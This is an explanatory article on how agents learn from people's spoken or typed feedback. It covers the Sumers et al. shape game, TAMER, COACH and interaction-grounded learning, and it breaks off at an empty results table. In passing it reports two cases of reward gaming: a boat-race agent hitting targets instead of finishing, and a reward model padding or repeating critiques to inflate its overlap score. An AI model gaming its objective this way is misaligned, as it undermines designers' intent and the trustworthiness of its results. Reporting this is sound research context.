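# Learning from natural-language human feedback: evaluative, corrective and descriptive remarks as training signals

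## What people say when they teach, and what an agent could learn from it

In machine learning, an agent that learns from natural-language human feedback, whether a robot or a piece of software, has to improve using ordinary comments from a person who knows what the result should be, without a numerical score. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a household robot that has to find out where its owner wants it to recharge. An owner who finds it charging in the living room, and approves, may say "Great job." An owner who finds it in the kitchen may say "You should have gone to the living room", while a less direct owner may say only "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen." Another person would know how to respond to any of these remarks, but each gives a machine different information, and much of the research concerns what exactly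 each one conveys.

The usual alternative is to write the goal down in advance. In reinforcement learning, where an agent improves by trial and error, a designer normally specifies a rule that rewards the agent for good behaviour. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, call this trivial for simple problems, where one point for a win and none for anything else will do. In a realistic task, the designer has to foresee every obstacle and trade-off between goals, and designers miss some. One agent in their survey had to drive a boat in a race and learned that it could score more by hitting special targets along the track than by heading for the finish. A person who watches and objects can supply what the designer left out. Older systems accepted such objections only as button presses for plus or minus one, choices between two recordings, demonstrations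 or commands. Natural language lets people object in their own words, but the agent then has to work out what they meant.

### A game with hidden values

Sumers and colleagues reduced the problem to a two-player game. One player, the learner, steers a robot around a screen with 20 coloured shapes, five in each corner. Each shape is worth between −10 and 10 points, but only the other player, the teacher, can see the values. The learner collects objects for eight seconds, then the teacher types whatever seems useful into a chat window, with no time limit, and the pair moves on to a new layout. Colour determines whether an object gains or loses points, and shape determines how many. For example, pink objects might gain points, and squares might gain or lose the most. There are 36 such codes, and different teachers get different ones. A learner who works out the code can do well on every later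 layout.

The *state* is the situation the agent faces, here the current layout. An *action*, written a, is what the agent does in that state. A learner could reach only one corner in eight seconds, so an action is a choice of one corner and one or more of the five objects there. That makes 4 × 31 = 124 possible actions on each level.

The *reward function* is the rule that gives each action a number for how much the teacher wants it. *Features* are the properties of an action on which that number depends. The game has nine, one for each pairing of three colours with three shapes, and φ(a) counts how many objects of each sort the action collects. The reward weights w set the points for each sort, so that

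R(a) = w · φ(a).

If w assigns 9 to pink squares and 2 to pink triangles, an action that picks up two pink squares and one pink triangle earns 2 × 9 + 2 = 20. The teacher knows w, but the learner does not. In the household version, w would record how much the owner minds having the robot in the kitchen.

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A sensible policy for the game is to take the action with the highest total under the current best guess at w. A *bandit* is a problem in which the agent picks from a set of actions, the result follows immediately, and the choice doesn't affect the situation it faces next. Sumers and colleagues point out that each level of the game amounts to a bandit with 124 arms, or possible actions. The charging robot has a harder problem because its choices affect where it starts next. If it drives to the kitchen, it has to choose its next action from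 there.

*Regret* measures how much the agent's ignorance has cost. It is the reward lost, summed over all T rounds, by not having taken the best action each time:

Regret(T) = Σ [R(best action in round t) − R(action taken in round t)], for t = 1 to T.

Suppose the best action is worth 30 points on each of three levels, and a learner earns 12, then 24, then 30. Its regret after three rounds is 18 + 6 + 0 = 24. Regret grows by the same amount every round if an agent keeps making the same mistake, and more and more slowly if it learns. The agent cannot compute its own regret because it does not know w, but the people who analyse the agent use regret to evaluate it.

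*Bayesian updating* is the rule for revising probabilities when evidence comes in. The learner starts with P(w), a probability for each possible set of weights. It then receives an utterance u and moves to

P(w | u) ∝ P(u | w) × P(w).

Suppose only two codes are possible, one where pink gains points and one where yellow does, and the learner considers them equally likely. The teacher types "pink circles". If a teacher who wants pink would type this six times in ten, and a teacher who wants yellow only once in ten (perhaps as a warning), the odds move from even to six to one in favour of pink. The factor P(u | w) is a *speaker model*, which assigns a probability to each thing a person might say, depending on what the person wants. The arithmetic is easy once those two figures are known, but there is no obviously right way to choose them.

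### Evaluative, corrective and descriptive remarks

The owner's three sentences to the robot are each a different kind of feedback. Sumers and colleagues distinguish the kinds by which part of the problem they refer to, and write f for the features a remark is about.

*Evaluative feedback* rates the agent's past behaviour. When one teacher in the game typed "Keep it up excellent", the features f were those of whatever the learner had just collected. The same words after a different action would refer to different features, so an agent that keeps no record of its actions can't use the remark.

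In *corrective feedback*, the teacher tells the agent what it should have done or should do instead, as in "Top left would have been better". Sumers and colleagues call this imperative feedback, and other papers call it instructive. Here f comes from the objects in the top left corner, which the learner may never have touched. To use the remark, the agent needs *grounding*, a link from words to the actions, objects or features they refer to. In the game, that means knowing which corner is the top left and what is in it. Grounding remarks in a house full of rooms and furniture is a research problem in itself.

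*Descriptive feedback* is about what matters or how the world works and names no action, as in "I think Yellow is bad". The features f are the ones the teacher mentions. The agent can interpret the remark without remembering its own behaviour, and the remark still holds on the next level, when the corners contain other things. But the agent must work out which actions the information favours.

These categories overlap more than their definitions suggest. *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents* (Hillier, Tan and Jiang, 2024) gives the example of a pupil who writes 18 + 17 = 25. A teacher can mark the sum incorrect, give the answer 35, or explain, "you forgot to carry over the tens term". The explanation is partly a judgement on what the pupil did and partly a pointer to the rule. Reworded as "you should have carried over the tens term", the paper's example of imperative feedback,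 it becomes a correction with almost the same content.

Evaluative remarks have another difficulty, which Arzate Cruz and Igarashi call credit assignment. People always react a little late, and they may be reacting to one moment or to a whole sequence of moves. "Good job" after eight seconds of collecting could be praise for the choice of corner, for the last object, or for leaving the yellow circle alone.

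### Where the three kinds come from

Sumers and colleagues took the division from research on classroom teaching. In *Focus on Formative Feedback*, Shute (2008) reviewed more than a hundred publications on feedback to pupils and adopted an older distinction between verification, which tells pupils whether an answer is right, and elaboration, which guides them towards the right one. Her list of feedback types, ordered roughly by complexity, includes some similar to each of the three kinds. Verification is evaluative. "Correct response" feedback gives the pupil only the answer. "Attribute isolation" presents the central attributes of the concept being studied, which is similar to a teacher's remark that yellow is the bad colour.

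Sumers and colleagues also cite this literature for the claim that descriptive feedback generally works best. The largest recent set of results comes from *The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020), which pools 435 studies with about 61,000 participants. It reports effects as d, the difference between two groups' average results in units of the standard deviation.

| Kind of feedback | Nearest type in Shute | Nearest type in Wisniewski and colleagues | Effect d (95% interval) | Number of effects |
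|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative | Verification | Reinforcement or punishment | 0.24 (0.06 to 0.43) | 39 |
| Corrective | Correct response | Corrective | 0.46 (0.39 to 0.55) | 238 |
| Descriptive | Attribute isolation | High-information | 0.99 (0.82 to 1.15) | 42 |

The order is as expected, but it is easy to overinterpret, because the columns match only loosely and the studies within each row disagree a good deal. What Wisniewski and colleagues call corrective feedback typically includes both whether an answer is right or wrong and the correct answer. Their high-information feedback adds to this advice on how pupils can monitor their own attention, emotions or motivation, which is of no use to a robot.

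Shute is more cautious still. She notes that in two earlier meta-analyses, about a third of the studies found that feedback made learning worse. In one experiment she describes, students read a long passage, answered 16 questions and then received feedback of varying complexity. Those who got only the correct answers did better, and learned more efficiently, than those who got full explanations. In another, students who received the right answers beat students who received general advice on a retention test, but the advantage vanished when they had to transfer what they had learned to a new task. A learner in the shape game needs transfer, since every level is new. Classroom feedback also does some of its harm by discouraging pupils who take it as critical or controlling, whereas an agent that updates probabilities can't be discouraged. The classroom results are a reason to expect the kinds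 of feedback to differ in value, but they don't establish how large the difference would be for a machine.

### What the pairs in the game said

Sumers and colleagues recruited 208 people online and formed 104 teacher-learner pairs. Each pair played a practice level and then 10 rounds, each on a new layout, for a total of 1,040 rounds. Both players earned a bonus based on the learner's score, which gave teachers a reason to teach well. The researchers did not tell teachers what kind of feedback to give. Teachers gave evaluative feedback in 63% of rounds, descriptive feedback in 34% and corrective feedback in 6%. These figures add up to more than 100% because a teacher could give more than one kind in a round.

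The counts come from a simple classifier that Sumers and colleagues trained on 685 hand-labelled utterances from pilot games. It scored 0.86 on a scale where 1 means no errors. That score is an average weighted by how common each kind of utterance is, so it could be high even if the classifier did badly on a rare kind. The 6% is therefore probably the least reliable of the three numbers, though only a large error would change the ranking.

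The game itself made corrections rare. To correct a learner fully, a teacher would have to describe the best of 124 actions, naming the corner and exactly which objects to choose there. Typing that pink squares are good is far less work, which is the explanation Sumers and colleagues give. The corrections teachers did send all pointed to a corner or a cluster of objects rather than an exact choice. The new layout in each round must have discouraged corrections too, because "top left" is useless advice once the objects have changed. Someone teaching a robot to load the same dishwasher every evening could keep using such advice, and might well correct more than describe. The 6% therefore reflects this task and is very weak evidence of how often people correct in general.

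During the game, teachers also moved from description to evaluation as their learners improved, and the trend reversed when learners did badly on the sixth level. Sumers and colleagues compare this to scaffolding, in which a teacher gives a lot of support early and withdraws it as the pupil gains competence. It also fits an older classroom result in Shute's review, where weaker students scored highest after elaborated feedback and stronger students after simple verification.

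The shift matters for any agent that learns from teachers' messages, because what a teacher types depends on how the agent has been doing. Praise late in the game goes mostly to learners who already know the code, so it teaches them little. It added even less here because both players could see the score after every round. The score also gave human learners information beyond the teacher's words, which complicates any comparison with a machine that has only the words. Even with this extra information, the pairs averaged only 44.3% of the highest possible score over the ten levels. Some learners ignored their teachers, and some teachers had misunderstood the game.

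People who talk to language models seem to produce a different mix of feedback. In *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of the obstacles to giving feedback to conversational agents, participants described knowing what they wanted but failing to phrase it so the model understood, and some restarted conversations that had gone badly. Their feedback rarely went beyond local corrections to the current task. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, sort the unprompted feedback in real chats into five classes: praise, pointing out a mistake with a correction, pointing out a mistake without one, repeating or rephrasing the request, and asking for clarification. The last two have no obvious place among evaluative, corrective and descriptive remarks. A user who types the same question again shows dissatisfaction without rating, correcting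 or explaining anything.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also tested whether such remarks help a current model, by having it revise an answer with and without seeing the user's remark. A larger model resolved the user's complaint in 89% of real cases with the remark and 70% without it, and a smaller model did so in 53% and 26%. A third model judged the results, but on the real chats it agreed only weakly with a human annotator (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). The test also favours the remark, because the judge asks whether the revision dealt with the complaint, and only one of the two revisions was written after seeing it. Better support comes from a second set of cases, in which they planted known errors in good answers. There the judge and the annotators agreed well (0.81), and the remark still raised the larger model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the smaller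 model's from 42.7% to 77.9%.

Before testing on real chats, they discarded about half of the remarks as matters of one user's taste. Their example is a person who asks for a pasta recipe and later wants it vegan. Such remarks are noise for a system that serves everybody, but they are the most useful kind for an agent trying to learn one person's weights w.

### What a unified treatment would have to supply

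A statistical theory that covered all of this would need four components. One is a single model, P(u | w), of how likely a speaker is to make any remark u, given weights w that describe what they want. For the same weights and the same recent behaviour, it should give sensible probabilities to "good job", "top left would have been better" and "yellow is bad". Sumers and colleagues built their learning models on one candidate, which assumes that a remark is more positive when the features it refers to are more valuable.

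The agent would also need a rule for combining remarks. Teachers repeat themselves and choose what to type based on what they typed before, so their remarks aren't independent evidence about w. This means the agent can't do a Bayesian update by simply multiplying the probabilities together. Five rounds of "good job" are weaker evidence than five independent confirmations, and the rule has to set how they weigh against one clear statement that squares are worth the most.

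A regret bound would help show how much feedback is enough, by guaranteeing that regret after T rounds is at most some stated amount. For the shape game, a useful bound would depend on the nine weights the learner has to find, not on the 124 actions available on every level, because a description of one feature gives information about many actions. Without a bound, it is hard to tell whether a figure like 44.3% is close to the best anyone could have done with those messages or far short of it.

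Finally, the theory needs an algorithm that works on the messages people actually write. The game had only three colours, yet teachers called one of them "pink", "magenta", "purple" and "violet". They also left out verbs, combined praise and advice in one message, and occasionally typed something unrelated to the game.

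## The view that a remark is a score

The simplest way for an agent to use a remark is to turn it into a number, so that "Great job" becomes, say, +1 and "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" becomes −1. The appeal is mostly practical. Reinforcement learning algorithms work with numbers, so a designer can then use any of them without building a machine that understands speech. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe some systems that use a simple verdict of good or bad to adjust the reward function, and others that use it to adjust the policy directly.

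People also often have only a verdict to give. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, note that a trainer sometimes knows that the agent has done badly but not why, which makes advice much harder to give than disapproval. Showing the agent what to do can be harder still, since many people who cannot fly a helicopter can judge whether one is flying well. Knox and Stone's method accepts button presses, a spoken "yes" or "no", or anything else that a program can convert to a *scalar* (a single number).

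Converting a remark into a score works best for evaluative remarks. A score for a corrective remark such as "You should have gone to the living room" records the displeasure but not where the learner should have gone. A descriptive remark can even get a score with the wrong sign. Suppose a learner in the shape game has just left all the yellow objects alone, and the teacher types "yellow ones are bad" to confirm that this was right. A program that scores the tone of the sentence will record a punishment.

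### TAMER: predict the signal, then act on the prediction

Knox and Stone called their method TAMER, for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. The agent learns to predict the number h that the trainer will give for taking action a in state s, and then takes whichever action has the highest prediction. In the version they tested, the prediction is a weighted sum of the action's features:

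Ĥ(s, a) = v · φ(s, a).

The weights v need a different letter from w, because they describe how the trainer hands out approval, which may differ from what the trainer wants. Each time a signal arrives, the agent compares it with the prediction and moves the weights a little towards it:

v ← v + α [h − Ĥ(s, a)] φ(s, a),

where α is a small step size. Take the shape game with all weights at zero and α = 0.1. The learner collects two pink squares and a pink triangle, and the teacher gives +1. The prediction was 0, so the error is 1, and the weight for pink squares rises to 0.2 and the weight for pink triangles to 0.1. The same haul now has a predicted score of 2 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5, and a second +1 would move the weights half as far.

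If the trainer gives no signal, the agent changes nothing, since the trainer may be satisfied or may have looked away. This discards some information, because some trainers communicate partly through silence. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) built algorithms that interpret feedback, including silence, according to the trainer's strategy.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise its total future reward, while a TAMER agent seeks only the highest immediate signal. Knox and Stone justify this by arguing that an attentive trainer considers the long-term effects of an action before judging it. The agent therefore doesn't need to work out these effects itself, and learning reduces to fitting a function to labelled examples.

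The remaining difficulty is that trainers take time to respond. In Tetris, the agent made less than one move per second, so trainers could respond to each move. In Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds. For this task, Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer was reacting to something that happened between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, and they spread the credit evenly over that interval.

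After two practice runs, nine people trained Tetris agents that cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. The quickest earlier learner in Knox and Stone's comparison cleared about five at that point and needed 120 games to reach 50. Some programs that learned without a trainer eventually did far better. One cleared more than 586,000 lines, but it took 3,000 games and had learned nothing in the first 500. In Mountain Car, 19 trainers produced agents that beat a standard algorithm over the first five attempts, after which a well-tuned version of that algorithm caught up. Trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the others. The results support the limited claim that a stream of plain verdicts from ordinary people can get an agent to decent performance quickly.

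### COACH: treat the signal as relative to current behaviour

TAMER works best if a trainer gives the same action roughly the same number every time. Knox and Stone had suspected that trainers would instead raise their standards as the agent improved. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), using a virtual dog that had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each online participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and the dog behaved accordingly for two episodes. In the third episode, every dog took the same "alright" route, which was safe but too long. Participants rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50.

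People mildly praised or scolded the dog for the first step of that last episode, depending on what they had seen it do before. Those who had been watching a bad dog gave the step 9.8 on average, those who had seen an alright dog gave −18.3, and those who had seen a good dog gave −10.8.

MacGlashan and colleagues model this with the *advantage function*. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a now and then follows its current policy π, and let V(s) be what it can expect if it simply follows π from the start. Then

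A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

which is how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 5 and 10. An agent that nearly always picks the worst one would get about +4 for trying the middle one. Once it has learned to pick the best, the middle one would get −5. And an action that the agent always takes has an advantage of zero, so a trainer can stop praising a habit once it is established.

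The dog study fits this only partly. If people's scores had matched the advantage exactly, the alright dog would have received about zero for behaving as usual, and the good dog, which had got worse, would have received the harshest scores. Instead the alright dog received the lowest average, although the difference between the two was not statistically significant. The experiment shows that feedback depends on past behaviour. The advantage function is one plausible form for that dependence, and people may also punish a lack of progress.

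The algorithm is COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. It has no model of the trainer. It stores a policy with adjustable parameters θ, where π(s, a) is the probability of choosing a in s, and puts the trainer's number where a standard algorithm would put its own estimate of the advantage:

θ ← θ + α h ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

Changing θ in the direction of the gradient ∇π(s, a) makes the action more likely. Praise moves the policy in that direction, and criticism moves it in the opposite one. Dividing by π(s, a) makes the updates larger for rare actions, to make up for how seldom the agent tries them. If the average signal equals Q(s, a) minus any amount that is the same for every action in that state, the policy converges to a local optimum, one that no small change would improve. A trainer can therefore be consistently generous or harsh without misleading the agent. *Convergence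 of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) gives a similar proof, under advantage feedback, for a variant of COACH in which a signal also affects earlier decisions.

The proof assumes that feedback equals the advantage on average, but no trainer computes advantages. In the COACH variant of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), trainers give only −1, 0 or 1, so the feedback sets the direction of the policy change but gives little information about its size. The designer also has to guess the trainer's reaction time. A delay of 0.2 seconds suited the original COACH robot, but the later system needed just over a second.

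That robot was a TurtleBot, a small wheeled machine, which MacGlashan and colleagues taught five behaviours involving a ball and a cylinder. It learned each in less than two minutes with COACH, but only the three simpler ones with TAMER. One of the researchers did the training and knew how COACH worked, so this was more a demonstration than a fair comparison. They also found a failure that follows from TAMER's update rule. They trained the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid rewards that added up to a large number, and to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both in view, it correctly stayed. They then rewarded it once for staying, and it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the reward TAMER had predicted, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying until moving forward looked better. In COACH, praise for an action always makes that action more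 likely.

### People use praise as a message

Both algorithms depart from the most literal use of a score, which is to treat praise as a reward for the agent to maximise. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) explains why that fails. Suppose an owner gives a dog, Fido, a biscuit for every step along the path to the house, meaning "yes, this way". If Fido cares only about biscuits, he should keep stepping forward and back and never go in. Ho and colleagues call this pattern a positive reward cycle. An owner who understood that Fido was maximising biscuits would reward only arrival, or punish the steps back enough to cancel the gain.

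To see which kind of teacher people are, the researchers had 39 participants score single steps by 24 virtual dogs on a grid of nine tiles, where the dogs were supposed to follow a path to a house and avoid a garden. The scale ran from an electric shock (−1) to treats (+1). Of the participants, 36 produced at least one positive reward cycle, a loop of steps whose scores add up to more than zero. The researchers counted a loop through the garden only if the participant had separately judged that a dog would like that mixture of rewards and punishments. One six-step loop earned an average of +1.20. Because the scale mixed physical and verbal responses, the researchers repeated the experiment with 80 more people to test whether the mixture had caused the cycles. Cycles were about equally common on a purely physical scale, from shock to biscuit, and on a purely verbal one, from harsh scolding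 to strong praise.

In the most direct test, Ho and colleagues had 180 people train virtual dogs that learned from their feedback. Some of the dogs maximised reward. Others treated each signal as evidence about which behaviour the teacher had in mind, using a Bayesian update over possible policies. People taught all the dogs to stay on the path, but only the second kind reliably learned to go into the house. A simulated teacher that rewarded arrival and punished mistakes could train every type. The human teachers didn't change their approach, and gave the reward-maximising dogs no less praise for intermediate steps even while those dogs were exploiting it. The same pattern appeared when the dogs never made random moves, and when the learner was a child.

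This is strong evidence against treating praise as a reward to be added up over time. It is weaker evidence against TAMER, which considers only the next signal and so has no reason to walk in circles. But the first experiment also raises a problem for TAMER. Only 15 of the 39 teachers rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 judged whether the tile was allowed, so they praised a dog for walking along the path in the wrong direction. An agent that takes the most praised action can't learn from such a teacher which direction is correct.

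MacGlashan and colleagues give a fuller reply in the COACH paper, which appeared two years before the 2019 article. They had its 2015 conference version, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, and two of them also co-wrote the later article. They agree that feedback is a comment on behaviour, and argue that it compares the behaviour with what the agent usually does. On that reading Fido would collect no reward on average, because the average advantage of an agent's own choices is always zero. Praise for the right steps would fade as he learned them, and he would be scolded for stepping back.

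Ho and colleagues measured whether praise fades in an experiment where the dog's improvement was scripted. After seven days of perfect performance, the six-step loop no longer earned a total clearly above zero, but people were still giving about +0.43 for each correct intermediate step, when its advantage should have been zero. COACH can tolerate some leftover praise if the trainer gives the same extra praise to every action in the same place. It cannot correct for the teachers who praised any step along the path, because steps forwards and backwards then look equally good.

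### Finding the score inside the reply

The methods so far require somebody to decide in advance which replies count as approval. In *interaction-grounded learning*, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2021, the agent has to learn this itself. It sees a state s, takes an action a, and receives a reply u, which could be a sentence, a gesture or a brain signal. The reply depends on a reward r, either 0 or 1, that the agent never sees. The agent has to learn both a decoder ψ, which estimates r from the reply, and a policy that earns a high r.

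This is impossible without some assumption. If the reply merely repeats the state and the action, it contains nothing about the reward that the agent didn't already know. The 2021 assumption was that once r is fixed, the reply does not depend on the state or the action. A satisfied person would react in the same range of ways whatever the agent had done to satisfy them. The agent also needs a baseline policy that is known to do badly. It then looks for the policy and decoder that together maximise

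V(π, ψ) − V(π_base, ψ),

where V(π, ψ) is the average decoded reward under π. In other words, it looks for behaviour that draws replies as unlike as possible from the replies that bad behaviour draws.

Speech often breaks the assumption, because people mention what the agent did. Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, show how badly the method can then fail. In their example, a person thinks of a number from 1 to 10 and the agent guesses it. The reply is the guess, plus one if it was right, with only the last digit kept. An agent that always guesses right produces every reply equally often, as does one that guesses at random, so the perfect policy scores 0 with any decoder. An agent that always guesses 1 is right only one time in ten, but it scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 with a decoder that treats the reply 1 as approval, because it gets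 that reply 90% of the time and a random guesser gets it 10% of the time.

The 2022 version weakens the assumption by letting the reply depend on both the reward and the action, but not on the state in any other way. The agent learns a separate decoder for each action and a function that predicts the reward from the state. It trains the decoders and the predictor to agree on real pairs of state and reply, and to disagree on pairs that the algorithm has shuffled. Under the assumption, they can do this only by tracking the reward r, because r is the only link between the state and the reply once the action is fixed.

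The agent still can't tell which of the two kinds of reply means yes, because the data would be exactly the same if all the rewards were reversed and the replies were not. To settle this, for each action the designer supplies a baseline policy whose average reward is known to be clearly above or below one half. With ten numbers to choose from, random guessing can serve as the baseline, since most guesses are wrong.

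Xie and colleagues tested the method on standard classification data and on a simulated brain–computer interface built from real brain scans, neither of which involves speech. For spoken feedback, even the weaker assumption covers mainly evaluative remarks. "Top left would have been better" violates it because the remark depends on what lay in the top left corner, which is part of the state. A decoder that only estimates whether r was 0 or 1 would also discard the content of the correction.

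### Scoring a critique against a person's critique

More recent work on language models keeps the score but uses the words to compute it. A *reward model* rates another model's answers so that training can favour the better ones. Some output only a number, while others read two answers, write a critique and then name the better one. Developers usually train this second type by rewarding it when its choice matches a person's. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, point out that with only two options a model can often choose correctly for bad reasons. They compared models' critiques with human ones for the same pairs of answers. Among correct choices, the critique was flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small specialised model. Their summary gives a range of 20–30%, which understates the last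 two figures.

Their remedy is to pay extra for the right reasons. Another language model extracts the main points from the human critique and from the reward model's critique, and measures how far they overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. The training reward is then

- −1 if the output is in the wrong format;
- 0 if the model picks the wrong answer;
- 1 if it picks the right answer, plus a bonus λ of at most 1 if the overlap exceeds 0.5.

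Human critiques are expensive, and most of the 164,000 training pairs have none. Another model, trained at the same time on the pairs that have critiques, predicts the bonus for the rest.

The resulting 7-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 0.648 over seven sets of test comparisons. Two earlier models built on the same base, and trained only on whether the choice was right, scored 0.576 and 0.590. Wang and colleagues' system scored 0.616 without the critique bonus, so the human critiques account for roughly half of the lead over the earlier models, and the rest comes from other differences in training. Three reward models of the same size that output only a number did better, at 0.657 to 0.687. Wang and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.730, ahead of a number-only model more than twice as large, which scored 0.718.

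A reward model can also learn to raise its score without giving better criticism. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the model for how many of the human's points it had covered, it produced many criticisms to cover as many points as possible. When they used a measure that penalises irrelevant points, it eventually learned to repeat the same criticism, and they had to instruct the model comparing its criticisms with the human's to check for repeats.

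### What 0.6 leaves out

Suppose an agent summarises a news story about a man who burned down his own warehouse to claim the insurance. It writes, "A fire destroyed a warehouse on Tuesday, and police have arrested the owner." The user replies, "The summary misses the motive." A program that turns remarks into scores between 0 and 1 might score this remark 0.6, meaning that the summary is decent but flawed.

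A TAMER agent can be given that number, 0.6, as feedback on the summary. Its features are whether a summary tells what happened, names a suspect, stays short and gives the motive. This summary has the first three but not the last, so φ = (1, 1, 1, 0). If all weights start at zero and α = 0.1, the new weights are (0.06, 0.06, 0.06, 0). The update multiplies the error by each feature's value, so the weight for the motive, the one feature the user mentioned, stays at zero. The agent now predicts a score of 0.18 for any summary with the first three features, whether or not it gives the motive.

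COACH does a little better if the designer subtracts the user's usual score, say 0.8, so that the signal becomes −0.2. The agent is then less likely to write the same summary again. But in the simplest version, which has a separate preference for each possible summary, the lost probability goes to all the alternatives, including ones that are longer, vaguer and still omit the motive. To find the fault from scores alone, the agent would have to vary one property at a time and wait for the user to score each attempt. It could have learned the fault at once from the user's sentence, which would also have helped with the next crime story.

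Unlike the sentence, the number does show how much the omission matters. "The summary misses the motive" could come from a user who was nearly satisfied or from one who found the summary useless.

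## Reading preferences off a remark by regression

A score for "The summary misses the motive" records how the user felt but not what the feeling was about. Sumers and colleagues record both. Their agent turns each remark into a number ζ (zeta) for its *sentiment*, or how positive or negative the words are, and a vector f for the features the remark is about. It then uses linear regression, with each remark as one data point, to find the reward weights w that best fit all the remarks so far. The method appears to be the first to put evaluative, corrective and descriptive remarks through a single statistical update.

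### From a remark to an equation

The model assumes that the sentiment of a remark follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on the value of whatever the remark is about:

ζ ~ Normal(f · w, σ²).

If yellow objects are worth about −16 to a teacher, the sentiments of remarks about yellow should be scattered around −16, with σ² setting the spread. This is a speaker model that reduces each remark to one number. It takes f as given, so it predicts how favourably a teacher will talk about a topic but not which topic the teacher will pick.

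The agent therefore has to find f, and it uses one rule for each kind of remark, based on that kind's definition. For an evaluative remark, it counts the features of the learner's last action, and for a corrective remark, it counts the features of the named alternative. For a descriptive remark, it marks the features mentioned.

The agent then divides f by its total so that the entries add up to 1. Three pink objects and one yellow one give 0.75 for pink and 0.25 for yellow, and ζ describes the average object in the haul. The sentiment comes from VADER, an existing program that rates the tone of social media posts from −1 to 1. Sumers and colleagues multiplied this rating by 30, which gives +17 for "Keep it up excellent", −10 for "Not a good move" and −16 for "I think Yellow is bad".

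The learner's belief about w is also a normal distribution. It has a best estimate m and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how unsure the learner is about each weight and how its errors on different weights go together. The learner starts with m = 0 and a variance of 25 for each weight. That puts about 95% of the probability between −10 and 10, the range of object values that players had seen in practice. After each remark,

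k = Σf / (f · Σf + σ²),

m ← m + k (ζ − f · m),

Σ ← Σ − k (Σf)ᵀ.

The term ζ − f · m is the gap between the sentiment the learner heard and the sentiment it expected, and k distributes that gap across the weights. TAMER's update has a similar form, but its step size α is fixed, while k shrinks as the learner becomes more certain.

### Two remarks, worked through

Suppose the game has only two features, pink and yellow. The noise variance σ² is 0.5, the value Sumers and colleagues used. The learner collects three pink objects and one yellow one, and the teacher's praise scores +17.

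Here f = (0.75, 0.25), so f · Σf = 25 × (0.75² + 0.25²) = 15.6, and adding the noise variance gives 16.1. The gain k is (18.75, 6.25) / 16.1 = (1.16, 0.39). The learner expected 0 and heard 17, so its new estimates are 19.8 for pink and 6.6 for yellow. The estimate for yellow rises too because yellow was in the haul.

The teacher now types "yellow is bad", which scores −16. This time f = (0, 1), and the learner predicted 6.6, so the gap is −22.6. The estimate for yellow falls to −15.5. The estimate for pink, which the teacher didn't mention, rises from 19.8 to 26.9.

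Pink's estimated value rises because the learner could infer from the praise only that three-quarters of pink's value plus a quarter of yellow's came to about 17, which many pairs of values would satisfy. If yellow turns out to be bad, pink must be worth more than the learner thought. Solving 0.75 × pink + 0.25 × (−16) = 17 gives 28 for pink, but the learner's initial belief that values are near zero lowers this to 26.9. The praise leaves a covariance of −7.3 between the two weights, so lowering one raises the other. TAMER's rule would leave pink's value unchanged.

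The result would be the same if the teacher had made the two remarks in the opposite order. In the real game, each of the nine pairings of colour and shape has its own weight, so "yellow is bad" covers three weights. After scaling, each counts for a third, so the remark is about their average.

### Three learners

Sumers and colleagues built three agents. The *literal* learner is the model as described, with simple text-processing steps added before it. It splits each message at punctuation marks and treats each piece as a separate remark, so praise and advice in one message become two data points. The classifier used to count the kinds of remark in the human games then decides which rule for f applies. Lists of word patterns identify mentions of corners, and other lists match synonyms such as "magenta" and "violet".

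The *pragmatic* learner adds two assumptions about how people talk. Teachers often typed "pink circles" or "top left" and left out the verdict, so when VADER finds no sentiment, this learner assigns +15. It also assumes that teachers mention the features that matter, so after each update it makes another with a sentiment of −30 for every feature the remark did not cover. The rationale was that unmentioned features are no use for decisions, but the rule treats them as bad, so even "yellow is bad" counts against pink and blue.

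The third learner is a small neural network with no rules for f. It takes the words of a message, averaged without regard to order, and the feature counts of what the learner collected, and outputs nine weights. Sumers and colleagues trained it on messages from the human games, paired with the teachers' true weights. Because most of those games had gone well, they discarded many of the good rounds so that praise would not dominate the training data, which left 388 rounds from 98 teachers. They then rewrote each round for all 36 colour-and-shape codes, changing the words and the object counts to match. They tested the network only on teachers and codes absent from its training data.

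Each of the three learners draws one set of weights at random from its current belief and takes the best action for those weights, so it tries more varied actions when it is less sure.

### The test with live teachers

In the live test, 148 new people each taught one of the three agents over ten levels. Sumers and colleagues also replayed the messages from the human games to each agent. In a separate test, they drew messages at random from the whole collection, let the agent update after each one, and scored it on 100 new levels. This method let them train an agent on only one kind of remark. All scores are percentages of the highest possible score.

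| Learner | Live teacher | Replayed messages | Random messages, all kinds | Evaluative only | Descriptive only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
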